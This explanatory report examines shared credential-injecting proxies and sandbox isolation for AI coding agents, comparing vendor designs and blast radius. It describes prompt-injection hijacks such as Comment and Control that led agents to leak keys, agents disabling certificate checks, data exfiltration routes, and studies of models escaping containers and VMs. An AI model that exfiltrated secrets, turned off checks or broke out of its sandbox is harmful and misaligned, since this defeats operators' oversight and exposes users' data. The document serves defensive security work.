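# Isolation and blast radius of shared proxies in AI agent infrastructure

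## Why sandboxed agents share a proxy

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. The model only produces text, so other software has to carry out the actions. In OpenAI's hosted service, described in *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), the model proposes a shell command, other software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model answers without proposing another command. A coding agent given a bug report might read the repository, install the libraries the project depends on, run the tests, change some code and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change.

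People who approve each of an agent's commands by hand tire of it and stop reading what they approve. The alternative is to run the agent's code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the host machine and partly from the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced approval requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. Some sandboxes are containers, which share the host's operating-system kernel, and others are microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the aim is to let a hostile user or rogue model run inside a sandbox without compromising the host or neighbouring sandboxes.

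### What an agent needs from the network

A sandbox with no network access would be easier to defend, and OpenAI's hosted containers have no access by default. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Shell*, to allow access, an administrator must first approve a list of domains, and the developer must then specify which of them a given container may contact. The guide's example lists the Python package index, its file server and GitHub.

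A sandboxed coding agent needs network access to fetch packages (ready-made libraries) from a public registry, clone repositories from a code host and push changes back, and call any APIs the task involves, such as those of a database or an issue tracker. In many set-ups, the software that calls the language model also runs in the sandbox, so the agent cannot take its next step without a connection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted services run that software outside the sandbox, but the commands inside still need packages and code.

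Open internet access is dangerous even when the sandbox has no flaw. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), from the hosting company Vercel, explains that a hostile program doesn't need to break out of its microVM if it can send everything it reads to an outside server. A firewall can limit the destinations, but it filters by address and port. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw) reports from a production system at the company V7 that a firewall that permits Anthropic's API permits every model, operation and key on that API, and cannot tell a push to a public repository from a push to a private one. Enforcing these distinctions requires a component that reads requests.

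### Keys within reach of hostile text

Most of these destinations also require a credential. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes a typical agent, which uses an Anthropic API key to run its model and a GitHub token to open a pull request. The easy way to supply them is in an environment variable or a file, but every program in the sandbox can read both. These keys are bearer credentials, so anyone who has the string can use it. Malicious code can copy a key to another server, and Tuttle notes that the copy may keep working long after the sandbox has stopped.

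Prompt injection makes this urgent for agents. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so an attacker can sometimes steer an agent by placing text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, a dependency or an issue that a stranger files on a public repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how an agent with shell access can then search configuration files, SSH keys, process information and workflow logs for secrets, and upload them or write them into a public issue or comment. Blocking unknown websites does not stop the agent from posting secrets on GitHub, because its job requires it to write there.

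SecurityWeek reports that researchers used an attack called Comment and Control to hijack three coding agents running on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, with crafted pull request titles, comments and issue text. Anthropic's security reviewer exposed credentials in its findings or in the log, and Google's Gemini agent exposed a full API key. The first design of Anthropic's Managed Agents hosting service had the same weakness. It ran generated code in the same container as the credentials, so according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with the tokens found there could start new sessions without restrictions and delegate work to them.

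Platforms settled on keeping the real key outside the sandbox. The agent holds at most a placeholder token, and a proxy outside adds the key to a request after it leaves (credential injection). In Deno's version, Willison (2026) explains, code in the sandbox finds a long dummy string in place of the OpenAI key, and the proxy swaps in the real key on calls to OpenAI, so a stolen dummy string is useless elsewhere. Anthropic was unwilling to rely on weaker tokens instead, reasoning that a narrow token is safe only if its issuer correctly guesses what a model cannot do with it, and models keep improving. Short-lived identity tokens, which a program exchanges for brief access to a service, make theft less useful, but Cloudflare observes that many services do not accept them.

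Injection prevents a hijacked agent from stealing the key, but not from misusing it. Loganathan (2026) writes in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that an agent needs "the effect of the credential". A hijacked agent still gets that effect for as long as it runs. It can also send other data in the sandbox, such as source code and customer data, to any destination the rules permit, so Vercel's claim that a compromised agent behind its injecting firewall has nothing to exfiltrate is true only of keys.

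### TLS, certificates and forward proxies

To add a key to someone else's request, a proxy has to get past encryption. Nearly all of this traffic uses TLS, the protocol that also secures web browsing. TLS encrypts the connection from end to end, so machines along the route can't read what they carry. It also lets the client verify the server's identity. The server presents a certificate, a file that ties a hostname to a cryptographic key and is signed by a certificate authority (CA). Each client has a list of CAs it trusts and rejects any certificate that doesn't trace back to one of them. Anyone who holds the signing key of a CA on that list can therefore impersonate almost any website to that client.

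A forward proxy is a server that connects to the destinations a client names, on the client's behalf. A program can ignore its proxy settings, so operators who rely on a proxy also configure the network outside the sandbox to drop traffic that bypasses it. In the simplest mode, passthrough, the proxy forwards the encrypted connection without decrypting it. The proxy can still read the hostname, which TLS normally sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, and observe the timing and volume of traffic. Tuttle says that Vercel's firewall handles ordinary permitted connections this way.

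A passthrough proxy can block a destination, but it can't inject a key, because the key belongs inside the encrypted part of the request. Injecting a key requires a decrypting proxy, which ends the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. The agent's software accepts this only because the operator has added its own certificate authority to the sandbox's trusted list. Every request that gets a key this way is briefly in plaintext inside the proxy.

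### Three kinds of shared intermediary

A shared intermediary is any service outside the sandboxes through which several agents' requests pass. An egress proxy, which handles traffic leaving the sandboxes, is the most general kind because it can carry traffic to any permitted destination. simedw describes an egress proxy that runs as a single process and listens on a separate internal address for each sandbox. Every run carries a short-lived token that identifies the customer and the run's permissions, and the proxy uses it to determine which domains and models to allow and which keys to insert. Because the proxy decrypts traffic, it has access to full requests and responses, including code on its way to a repository and the results of database queries.

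A model gateway handles only calls to language models. It forwards them to one or more providers and holds the provider keys. Vercel sells one called AI Gateway and shows sandboxed code calling it without access to the key. An agent's prompts contain the files it has opened and the output of its commands, because the model has no other access to them. A gateway's traffic therefore amounts to a running transcript of the agent's work, even though it is limited to model calls.

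NVIDIA describes a router for its OpenShell sandboxes that removes any credential the sandbox sends with a model call and adds the real one. The router doesn't protect credentials for other services, such as GitHub, which OpenShell supplies as environment variables that a prompt-injected agent could search.

A package proxy is an internal mirror and cache from which sandboxes install software without contacting public registries. Artifactory, a commercial package repository, is a common choice. Loganathan suggests redirecting requests for public registries to such a mirror so that the agent's usual install commands keep working. The proxy receives the names and versions of the packages each sandbox requests, which are seldom very confidential, and it may hold a registry credential. The packages it sends back matter more, because sandboxes execute the code they install. An attacker who controls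 the proxy therefore has a way into every sandbox that installs from it.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The platforms announced their designs within about seven months of each other. On 20 October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code on the web, in which a proxy checks each Git operation, including the branch it would push to, and attaches the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. Deno launched its sandbox with placeholder tokens at the start of February 2026, and Vercel added header injection the same month. On 9 March GitHub described a design that keeps model tokens in an isolated API proxy and credentials for the agent's tools in a separate gateway. Two days later OpenAI published an account by Xu and colleagues of its design, which keeps placeholders in the container and applies secrets only for approved domains. Anthropic presented Managed Agents on 8 April, according to *Scaling Managed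 Agents* (2026), businessdatasolutions' summary of the launch post. Cloudflare followed on 13 April, and LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, on 21 May.

These dates show when vendors offered or described the feature, not how many agents run behind it. None of these vendors originated the idea. Willison mentions that the hosting company Fly already had a project using the same pattern. The removal of keys is also incomplete. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps tokens for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox, but it uses a repository's access token to clone the code and adds that token to the local copy's Git settings for later pushes.

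Agents don't strictly need to share a proxy. GitHub places its API proxy on the machine that runs the workflow, and Cloudflare runs its proxy code on the same machine as the sandbox. But sharing is practical, as simedw points out, because one long-running process can serve sandboxes that come and go, and it gives the operator a single place to insert secrets, apply policy, count model usage and trace what happened. Infisical, which builds such a product and acknowledges its bias, recommends a central gateway for one or many agents. It recommends putting the gateway on a separate host because, if the agent and gateway shared a kernel, a flaw in that kernel would undo the separation between the agent and the keys.

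### Blast radius, with 1,000 agents

The blast radius of a component is everything exposed or disabled when it fails or an attacker takes it over. It consists of the plaintext and credentials exposed, the systems reachable from the component, and the agents that stop working if it stops.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding agents, each in its own sandbox with three credentials, for a model provider, a code host and a package registry. That is a modest number of agents by current standards. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes one sandbox supplier, Modal, as scaling to hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Storing the credentials in the sandboxes creates 1,000 places that can each leak three, whereas a shared decrypting proxy holds all 3,000 in one place.

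| | Keys in the sandboxes; attacker takes over one sandbox | Keys in a shared decrypting proxy; attacker takes over the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext exposed | One agent's files, prompts and results | Traffic of up to 1,000 agents while the attacker is present |
| Credentials exposed | 3 | Up to 3,000 |
| Systems reachable | Whatever that agent may contact | Whatever any agent may contact, plus internal services the proxy uses, such as a secret store |
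| Agents disabled | 1 | Up to 1,000 |

The problem in the last row does not require an attacker. LangSmith's proxy can fetch credentials on demand from a service the customer runs, and Loganathan notes that the proxy rejects the agent's request when the fetch fails. Rejecting the request is the safe choice, but it means that a failure in one credential service can stop every agent that relies on it.

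For a rough estimate of the risk in the credentials row, suppose that over some period each agent has a probability *p* of leaking the keys if they are in its sandbox, or a probability *r* of taking over the proxy if the keys are there instead. Suppose also that the agents are independent of one another. The result then depends heavily on whether the 1,000 agents use the same three keys or each have their own.

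When every sandbox holds the same three keys, a leak from any one sandbox exposes the keys that all of them use. If each of 1,000 sandboxes independently leaks its keys with probability *p*, the probability of at least one leak is $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent when *p* is one in a thousand. Moving the keys into a shared proxy replaces *p* with *r*, the probability that the agent in a given sandbox takes over the proxy. This lowers the risk as long as taking over a proxy is harder than reading an environment variable, which it surely is.

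With separate keys for each agent, the comparison is much closer. A leak from one sandbox now exposes three credentials, so the expected loss across the 1,000 sandboxes is 3,000*p*. A takeover of the proxy exposes all 3,000, and any of the 1,000 agents could cause it, so the expected loss is roughly 3,000 × 1,000*r* when *r* is small. The proxy has the lower expected loss only if it is about a thousand times harder to take over than a sandbox's environment is to read.

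A proxy may well be harder to compromise than an agent. Comment and Control needed only text that a stranger can post on GitHub, whereas taking over a proxy usually requires a flaw in its software or configuration. But nobody has published a value for *r*, and assuming independence understates the risk of both designs, since one poisoned package can reach many sandboxes and every agent behind a proxy can try to exploit the same flaw in it. The calculation also leaves out plaintext exposure, reachable systems and outages. Removing 1,000 copies of a key protects it from an agent that has been tricked into reading its own environment, but the proxy that replaces them must accept requests from all 1,000 agents, any of which may be hostile, so it is unclear whether the change is still a gain.

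## How a decrypting proxy handles a request, and what it holds

How much an attacker gains by taking over a shared proxy depends on what the proxy holds at the time, and it collects something at each stage of a request. Suppose a sandboxed agent opens a pull request on GitHub. Its GitHub client prepares an HTTPS POST request to `api.github.com`, with the repository named in the path and the title and description of the change in the body. The Authorization header contains a placeholder instead of the real GitHub token.

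### Getting the request to the proxy

Most client libraries find the proxy through an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. A program can ignore the variable by opening its own network socket, so simedw treats it as a convenience and enforces use of the proxy with a firewall outside the sandbox. Each agent run gets its own virtual network, and the firewall accepts packets only to the proxy's address and port. It also drops DNS, the lookups that turn hostnames into addresses, because an agent can smuggle data out inside the names it looks up. The proxy does the lookups instead.

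Nous Research's Hermes Agent depends more heavily on the variables. Its sandboxes reach the network through iron-proxy, an open-source proxy. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* lists programs that open raw sockets among the things this setup does not protect against.

A client configured to use the proxy first sends a CONNECT request, which names the host and port in plaintext. With a transparent proxy, such as Cloudflare's or LangSmith's, the client connects as usual and the proxy reads the hostname from the first message of the TLS handshake. Either way, the proxy checks the hostname against its list of allowed destinations.

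A permitted domain name can still resolve to an address inside the operator's network, including the metadata address where a cloud machine gets its credentials. The proxy therefore has to check the address as well as the name. simedw's proxy refuses private addresses and connects only to the address it checked, which stops the domain's owner from switching the address after the check. Chaining proxies weakens this defence. According to iron-proxy's *Changelog*, when iron-proxy sends traffic through a corporate proxy, it checks the corporate proxy's address against its list of forbidden addresses, but not the final destination's.

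At this stage the proxy has little more than a record that a particular sandbox contacted GitHub at a particular time. A passthrough proxy would never get more than this.

### A certificate made on the spot

The client now expects a certificate for `api.github.com`. The proxy can't use GitHub's certificate because it doesn't have GitHub's private key, so it makes a new certificate for the same hostname and signs it with the private key of its own certificate authority. mitmproxy, the open-source program that simedw uses, creates these certificates on demand, one per host. The client accepts the certificate because the sandbox trusts the proxy's authority. The client and proxy then agree on session keys, which are temporary keys that encrypt this one connection.

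Python, Node.js and curl look for trusted certificates in different places, so simedw sets five environment variables to make them all trust the authority. If the operator misses one, some client reports a TLS error, and the agent is likely to respond by turning off certificate verification. According to simedw, this may not break the sandbox, but the agent may also disable verification in the code it writes. Some clients accept only a particular built-in certificate or issuer (certificate pinning) and may reject the proxy's certificate even if the authority is on the trusted list.

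After the handshake, the proxy holds the authority's signing key, the new certificate's private key, and the session keys for its connection to the agent.

### Checking the request and adding the token

The proxy can now read the request, so it can apply rules about more than the hostname. In one example from Cloudflare's announcement, the proxy logs and rejects every non-GET request, which would let an agent read from GitHub but not open a pull request. simedw's proxy also reads request bodies and can block writes to private repositories while allowing reads from public ones.

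According to LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy*, LangSmith can attach different credentials to different paths on one host, but the pattern `/v1/*` also matches `/v10` because the proxy compares only the text before the final slash. The proxy could therefore send a credential meant for one part of an API to another.

The proxy then fetches the real token and puts it in the header. iron-proxy replaces the placeholder token wherever it is configured to search. Cloudflare's handler sets the header itself, so the sandbox doesn't need to send a placeholder. Pushing code with Git over HTTPS uses a different header format, in which the token is encoded in base64, so a search for the placeholder's literal text would miss it unless the proxy decoded the header first. LangChain's GitHub example avoids the search by using two rules, one for the API and one for Git, that each write the complete header.

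An agent might also send a working credential of its own. For example, a hijacked agent could use an attacker's key for a permitted model provider to send data to the attacker's account there. iron-proxy has a setting that rejects any request to a protected host if the request lacks the expected placeholder, but it is off by default.

By now the proxy holds the complete request in plaintext and the real GitHub token. It also has whatever access it needed to fetch the token, such as a login for a secret store.

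### The second connection and the response

To reach GitHub, the proxy opens its own TLS connection and checks GitHub's real certificate. The agent can't make this check because it only sees the certificate the proxy made. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes a proxy for its sandboxes that also validates the real service's certificate. If a proxy skipped the check, an impostor could collect the real tokens of every agent using that proxy, and no client in a sandbox would notice.

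GitHub creates the pull request and returns its details. The proxy decrypts the response with a second set of session keys, re-encrypts it with the first set and sends it to the agent. It may also write a log entry or read the response. simedw's proxy, for instance, extracts usage figures from model responses for billing.

A response to this request reveals little, but the same path carries the contents of private repositories and the model's answers. Freestyle, another sandbox provider, warns that inspecting HTTPS exposes cookies as well, and a stolen cookie can give access to a logged-in account.

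### How long each item stays

| In the proxy | How long it stays | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response bodies | Usually until the request ends | Read code, prompts and results, or alter them in transit |
| Real credentials | Until the process stops or a cache expires | Use them from anywhere until they expire or the provider revokes them |
| Access to the secret store | Often as long as the proxy runs | Fetch credentials that no agent has used yet |
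| Session keys | One connection, which may carry many requests | Decrypt that connection, including a recording of it |
| Private key of a minted certificate | Until the proxy discards it or the certificate expires | Impersonate one host to sandboxes that trust the authority |
| Signing key of the authority | From one sandbox's lifetime to ten years | Impersonate any host to those sandboxes |
| Logs | Until the operator deletes them | Learn which agents contacted which services |

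The credentials are the most immediately useful items to a thief, who does not need to find them on disk. Nous Research acknowledges that iron-proxy holds real keys in its process memory, where another process under the same user account could read them. A crash can also write that memory to a file.

Caching affects how quickly a replacement key reaches the proxy. Docker Sandboxes, which run agents in microVMs on a developer's computer, can fetch a secret from a password manager when the proxy needs it. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy then keeps the value for 55 minutes by default. Hermes can use the Bitwarden secret manager but reads it only when the proxy starts. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* says requests pick up a changed secret immediately. However quickly the proxy gets the new key, only the provider can disable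 a stolen copy of the old one, by revoking it.

Short-lived credentials are another way to limit the damage. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes 60-second tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. An attacker who copies a token and leaves can use it for at most a minute, but one who stays in the proxy gets a new token every minute.

A proxy's logs usually last longer than anything else it holds, except a long-lived signing key. Hermes logs every request, including refused ones, and appends to the same file across restarts until the operator sets up rotation. Even a log without message bodies shows which sandbox contacted which service. A poorly designed log can also contain credentials. For example, Google's Gemini API accepts its key in the URL, so a proxy that logged full URLs after inserting the key would save the key to disk.

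### Why a stolen signing key outlasts the intrusion

If an intruder in the proxy copies the signing key, the operator can't disable that copy by fixing the flaw, restarting the process and replacing every provider key, because the sandboxes still trust certificates signed with it. Until the authority's certificate expires or the operator removes it from every sandbox, the intruder can make a certificate for any hostname and the sandboxes will accept it. The authority is private, so no outside body will revoke it.

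The thief also needs to get between a sandbox and its proxy, either by redirecting the sandbox's traffic or by controlling a machine on the route. They could then read prompts and source code, and return altered responses, such as a package with malicious code added. They would see placeholder tokens but not the real ones, which the genuine proxy adds later. A placeholder is still useful to a thief who can reach the genuine proxy. The thief could not use the signing key to decrypt recordings of earlier traffic, because modern TLS negotiates fresh session keys that cannot be worked out from it.

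How long a stolen key stays useful varies widely. Hermes creates a certificate authority whose certificate lasts ten years, stores the key in a file that only its owner can read, and relies on the operator to rotate it manually. But traffic between the sandbox and the proxy stays on one machine, so a thief would also need access to that machine's network.

Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its key in a helper process outside the sandbox. Lens also creates one per sandbox, holds the key only in memory and destroys it when the sandbox exits. If the company with 1,000 agents used one shared ten-year authority, a thief who stole its key could impersonate websites to all of them for years. With an authority per sandbox, the thief would need 1,000 keys to reach every agent, and each key would work only until that agent's sandbox stopped.

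Other products fall between these extremes. The nono proxy's source code on docs.rs shows an authority that lasts 24 hours by default. An option reuses one authority across sessions, storing its key in the macOS Keychain and its certificate in the user's trusted list. Theft of that key could endanger other programs on the Mac as well as the agent. Alibaba Cloud signs with a platform authority, which suggests that many sandboxes depend on one key. iron-proxy can sign with a short-lived intermediate authority under a long-lived root. If the operator keeps the root's key elsewhere, an attacker who breaks into the proxy gets only the intermediate key, which soon becomes useless.

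### Four implementations compared

| | Where the real secrets are | Which HTTPS traffic the proxy decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outbound Workers | The Worker's environment or a key-value store | All of it on port 443 by default for Sandboxes; none by default for plain Containers |
| Docker Sandboxes | The operating system's keychain, a protected file, or an outside secret manager | Traffic through its forward proxy |
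| iron-proxy in Hermes | A settings file on the host or Bitwarden, then the proxy's memory | All traffic it receives for permitted hosts |
| LangSmith auth proxy | Workspace secrets, encrypted write-only values, or the customer's own credential service | Only hosts with a credential rule or callback, unless the operator adds attribution labels |

Cloudflare's outbound Workers are small programs written by the customer, who decides what they log or keep. A Worker can look up a different secret for each sandbox, and Cloudflare encrypts the key-value store at rest. Cloudflare's *Outbound traffic* notes that requests on ports other than 80 and 443 never reach the Worker, so it cannot inspect them or add a key.

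Docker stores secrets in the system keychain, which controls each application's access. On a Linux machine without a keychain, such as a headless server, Docker falls back to a file that any process with read permission can copy. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, traffic can go through a forward proxy or a transparent one, depending on how the client is set up, and only the forward proxy injects credentials. Docker describes the forward proxy as a deliberate man in the middle that decrypts requests, applies policy and encrypts them again under its own certificate authority. It adds secrets only to HTTPS requests, because a key sent over plain HTTP would be readable along the route.

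Hermes's default list of permitted hosts contains only model providers, so the proxy would refuse the example request to GitHub until the operator added that host. This makes the default proxy closer to a model gateway than to a general egress proxy.

LangSmith decrypts the least by default. If the operator has configured a credential for GitHub but not for the Python package index, the proxy decrypts the GitHub traffic and passes the rest through encrypted. Operators can unintentionally change this by using attribution labels, such as a cost-centre code, which the proxy adds to outgoing requests. To add the labels, the proxy must decrypt traffic to every HTTPS destination it handles, including those that need no credential, which greatly increases the plaintext available to a thief.

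A LangSmith customer can have its own service issue the credentials. According to LangChain, the proxy then tells that service which sandbox made the request and which host the request is for, and caches the returned headers for a period the customer chooses. The long-term credential can then stay with the customer's service, and an attacker who compromised the proxy would find only the cached tokens.

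### Requests that need a signature

A proxy can supply a credential by swapping a header when the credential travels in the request. Under Amazon Web Services (AWS) Signature Version 4 (SigV4), the client instead signs the request with a secret key, and AWS calculates the signature again with its own copy of the key. As Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* points out, AWS never receives the secret key directly, so the request contains no placeholder for a proxy to replace.

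The calculation uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Writing $H(k, m)$ for the HMAC of message $m$ under key $k$, the client first derives a signing key from its secret $s$, the date $d$, the region $r$ and the service $v$:

$$k = H(H(H(H(\text{"AWS4"} + s,\ d),\ r),\ v),\ \text{"aws4\_request"})$$

The signature is $H(k, m)$, where $m$ includes the time and a hash of the request's method, path, selected headers and, usually, body. An agent with a placeholder secret produces a signature that AWS will reject, so the proxy has to replace it with one calculated using the real secret.

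To sign a request with AWS SigV4, the proxy must hold the whole body and hash it before sending anything, because the signature goes in a header and headers precede the body. According to NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*, OpenShell limits these bodies to 10 MiB and rejects larger ones. For large uploads, it offers a mode that marks the body as unsigned and streams it, but some services, including the model service Bedrock, require a signed body. The proxy also can't handle uploads in which the client signs each chunk separately, because it can't reproduce those signatures.

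Support for re-signing AWS requests varies, even between products that use the same proxy. LangSmith re-signs them, and iron-proxy can too. iron-proxy reads the region and service from the agent's placeholder signature and by default signs for any region and service, so an operator who wants to limit an agent to one service has to list that service. Hermes uses iron-proxy but doesn't support re-signing. Any real AWS keys in its environment stay in the sandbox, as does any Google Cloud service-account file. Nous Research warns operators that isolation is incomplete for those providers.

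Google's service accounts need an extra step because the account file contains a private key, which a program uses to obtain a temporary access token. LangSmith keeps the file outside the sandbox, obtains the token itself and puts it in the header. After that, the request works like the one to GitHub.

Re-signing slightly reduces what an eavesdropper in the proxy can take from a single request. A bearer token copied from a header works for other requests, whereas an AWS signature covers only one request and expires after a few minutes. However, the proxy still holds the secret that produces the signatures.

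### What injection achieves

Injection stops even code with full administrator rights in the sandbox from copying the key. The operator can also cut off access by changing a rule at the proxy, without searching for copies in old sandboxes.

This holds only if the agent cannot reach another copy of the secret. Docker has a mode in which the agent works on a private clone of a repository, but the sandbox can still read the original directory, including files that Git ignores. Passwords in a local `.env` file therefore remain readable, even if the proxy protects the keys in the keychain.

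The agent can still do anything with the key that the proxy's rules and the key's own permissions allow, and those permissions are often broader than the task needs. Docker's instructions for GitHub use the developer's existing command-line token, and service secrets are available to all sandboxes by default. An agent with a job in one repository may therefore be able to act as the developer in others. LangChain similarly warns that mounting an AWS storage bucket read-only blocks writes only through the file system, so the agent can still write through the storage API if the role allows it. Docker keeps the SSH private key on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature with it.

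If an agent sends stolen data to a permitted host, Hermes's log records the request but doesn't stop it.

The key can also come back in the response. Some services repeat the request's headers in an error message or debugging page, and LangChain warns that destinations can echo the headers its proxy adds. Docker's proxy searches responses for custom secrets it has just inserted and masks them, including versions in base64 and other common encodings. Docker says the filter doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way connections, and would miss a secret that a service split between two fields. The filter also applies only to custom secrets, an experimental feature, and not to the standard kind that Docker recommends for model providers and GitHub. Sending each key to as few hosts as possible reduces the chance of an echo.

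Some services issue new credentials in their responses, and filtering for the original key won't find those. Docker handles one case by masking the tokens returned when an agent signs in through OAuth, unless the configuration turns this off. AWS's STS service returns temporary credentials, and one of NVIDIA's example policies has the proxy sign any call to it. If the account's permissions allow the call, the agent receives a working AWS credential that it can use elsewhere until it expires, even though it never saw the key used to sign the request.

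## What a sandbox boundary protects against, and what it leaves open

A sandbox has three boundaries, which separate code from the host, the workload from the network, and one identity from another. A proxy can keep a key away from an agent only while the agent's code stays inside the sandbox and its traffic can leave only through the proxy. Vendors call both of these restrictions sandboxing, but different software enforces them, and either can fail while the other holds. The identity boundary determines whose credentials a request can carry.

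### Separating code from the host

Programs use system calls to request that the operating-system kernel open files, start processes and send data. An attacker who takes over the host's kernel controls every sandbox on that machine. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

In a process sandbox, the agent runs as an ordinary program on the host, and the kernel restricts what it may do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent can read files and write inside its workspace, but has no network access by default. This design relies on the whole host kernel and the program that applies the rules. In Claude Code, that program also determines whether each command runs in the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected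 prompt or a tired user's click can cause a command to run outside it.

Containers rely on two kernel features. Namespaces give a program its own view of files, processes and the network, and cgroups limit its use of the machine's resources. Containers do not virtualise the hardware, as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains, so the program still runs directly on the host's kernel. A kernel bug that one container can trigger therefore puts every container on that host at risk, which *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives as a reason for using virtual machines.

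gVisor puts a substitute kernel, an ordinary program called Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry handles most system calls itself, and a helper called Gofer passes file requests to the host. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates this as weaker than a virtual machine because the host still handles some of the calls. An attacker would usually have to break Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that Sentry's limited set of calls can trigger.

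A microVM's separate kernel runs on virtual hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, emulates a network card and a disk but leaves out USB, graphics and most other devices, so there is less code to attack. The host's security still depends on the hypervisor, which on Linux is a part of the kernel called KVM, and on the program that emulates the devices.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five products on one Linux server with default settings. E2B, which uses Firecracker, could make only 55 different system calls to the host, and gVisor could make 84. Daytona, a container product, had no filter because its developers chose to start containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual one. In 28 checks for information about the host, Daytona exposed ten items, including disk serial numbers, while gVisor exposed two and E2B none.

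A product's use of microVMs does not establish how strong its isolation is. Arrakis, another microVM product, made KVM itself available inside the sandbox. Code running there could reach 12 of 14 kernel features that past exploits have used, compared with 11 for Daytona, 7 for E2B and 5 for gVisor. These counts are hard to compare because a feature reached inside a microVM generally belongs to the guest's kernel, whereas one reached inside a container belongs to the host's. Products also differ in how they handle updates, and E2B's self-hosted version had kept the same default Firecracker build for 399 days. The study assumed a single operator running untrusted code, so it did not test whether one customer could attack another.

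### What isolation costs

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system, measured start-up times of 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor and 2.4 for Firecracker. *Tracekit Box* reports a Firecracker boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The two Firecracker figures probably cover different steps, since booting a virtual machine takes less time than getting a container ready inside it. An operator can also start machines in advance and keep them idle.

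Once an agent is running, stronger isolation adds little delay compared with the time the agent spends waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection in a healthcare deployment where model responses took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads were 20 to 40 per cent slower, which would affect a large software build more than an agent that mostly calls a model. For most agents, speed is a poor reason to choose a container over stronger isolation.

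### How often current models break out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested whether models given a shell in a container could read a file outside it. The researchers planted a known weakness in each of 18 set-ups, with weaknesses ranging from careless configuration to kernel flaws. They ran everything inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape would do no harm. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

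Large models escaped easily from containers with common configuration mistakes. At the third of five difficulty levels, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, and neither succeeded at the two hardest levels. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts, but the token limit had been raised to 100 million, so the better model doesn't account for all of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox while trying to escape.

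Every container in this test had a flaw, so the results measure how well models find and exploit flaws, not how often patched, carefully configured containers have them. Models also found four routes the researchers had not intended, including default login details left in the surrounding virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as a bare minimum, with a container inside it.

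An ordinary virtual machine may not be enough either. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a standard QEMU/KVM machine on his own computer. He counts three escapes, although in the first the model only crashed the host with an exploit he thought needed a little more work. After he updated the kernel, the model got out through flaws in the library that gave the machine its network connection. He then rebuilt the software from the latest source, and the model found previously unknown flaws and escaped again.

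The same model did not escape from Firecracker, though the researcher thought it might have with more time. It did crash the host, using kernel flaws that already had fixes. On a server with many microVMs, such a crash would stop every agent, even if no data crossed between them. The test used one computer running an old Debian release with processor security mitigations turned off, so it doesn't establish a general escape rate. Neither study tested gVisor or a process sandbox.

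| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host | Measured cost | Tests with recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The whole kernel, and any files the rules allow | No published figure in these studies | None in these studies |
| Container | The whole kernel | 0.57 s to start | Mythos Preview escaped at least once from each of 18 flawed set-ups |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, through 84 permitted system calls | 0.68 s to start; 2–5 ms per new connection; sequential reads 20–40% slower | None in these studies |
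| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor and the device emulator, with 55 permitted system calls | From a few hundred milliseconds to 2.4 s to start | GPT 5.6-Cyber crashed the host but did not escape |

### Separating the workload from the network

Code isolation does not restrict where a program can send data. Limiting this requires separate controls, such as simedw's combination of a virtual network for each run, an outside firewall and a mandatory proxy. Firecracker lets the host choose which channels to offer the guest over vsock, a direct link between the two.

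These controls depend on the host's kernel, the firewall's configuration and the proxy's rules. They stop hijacked code from contacting an attacker's server or connecting directly to a neighboring sandbox.

According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell uses a small broker inside the sandbox to catch the agent's attempts to open connections and forward them to a supervisor in a separate container. The supervisor checks the rules, adds any credentials and opens the real connection. Hostile code might bypass the broker because both run in the same sandbox, so OpenShell also blocks every network path except the one to the supervisor.

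### Separating one identity from another

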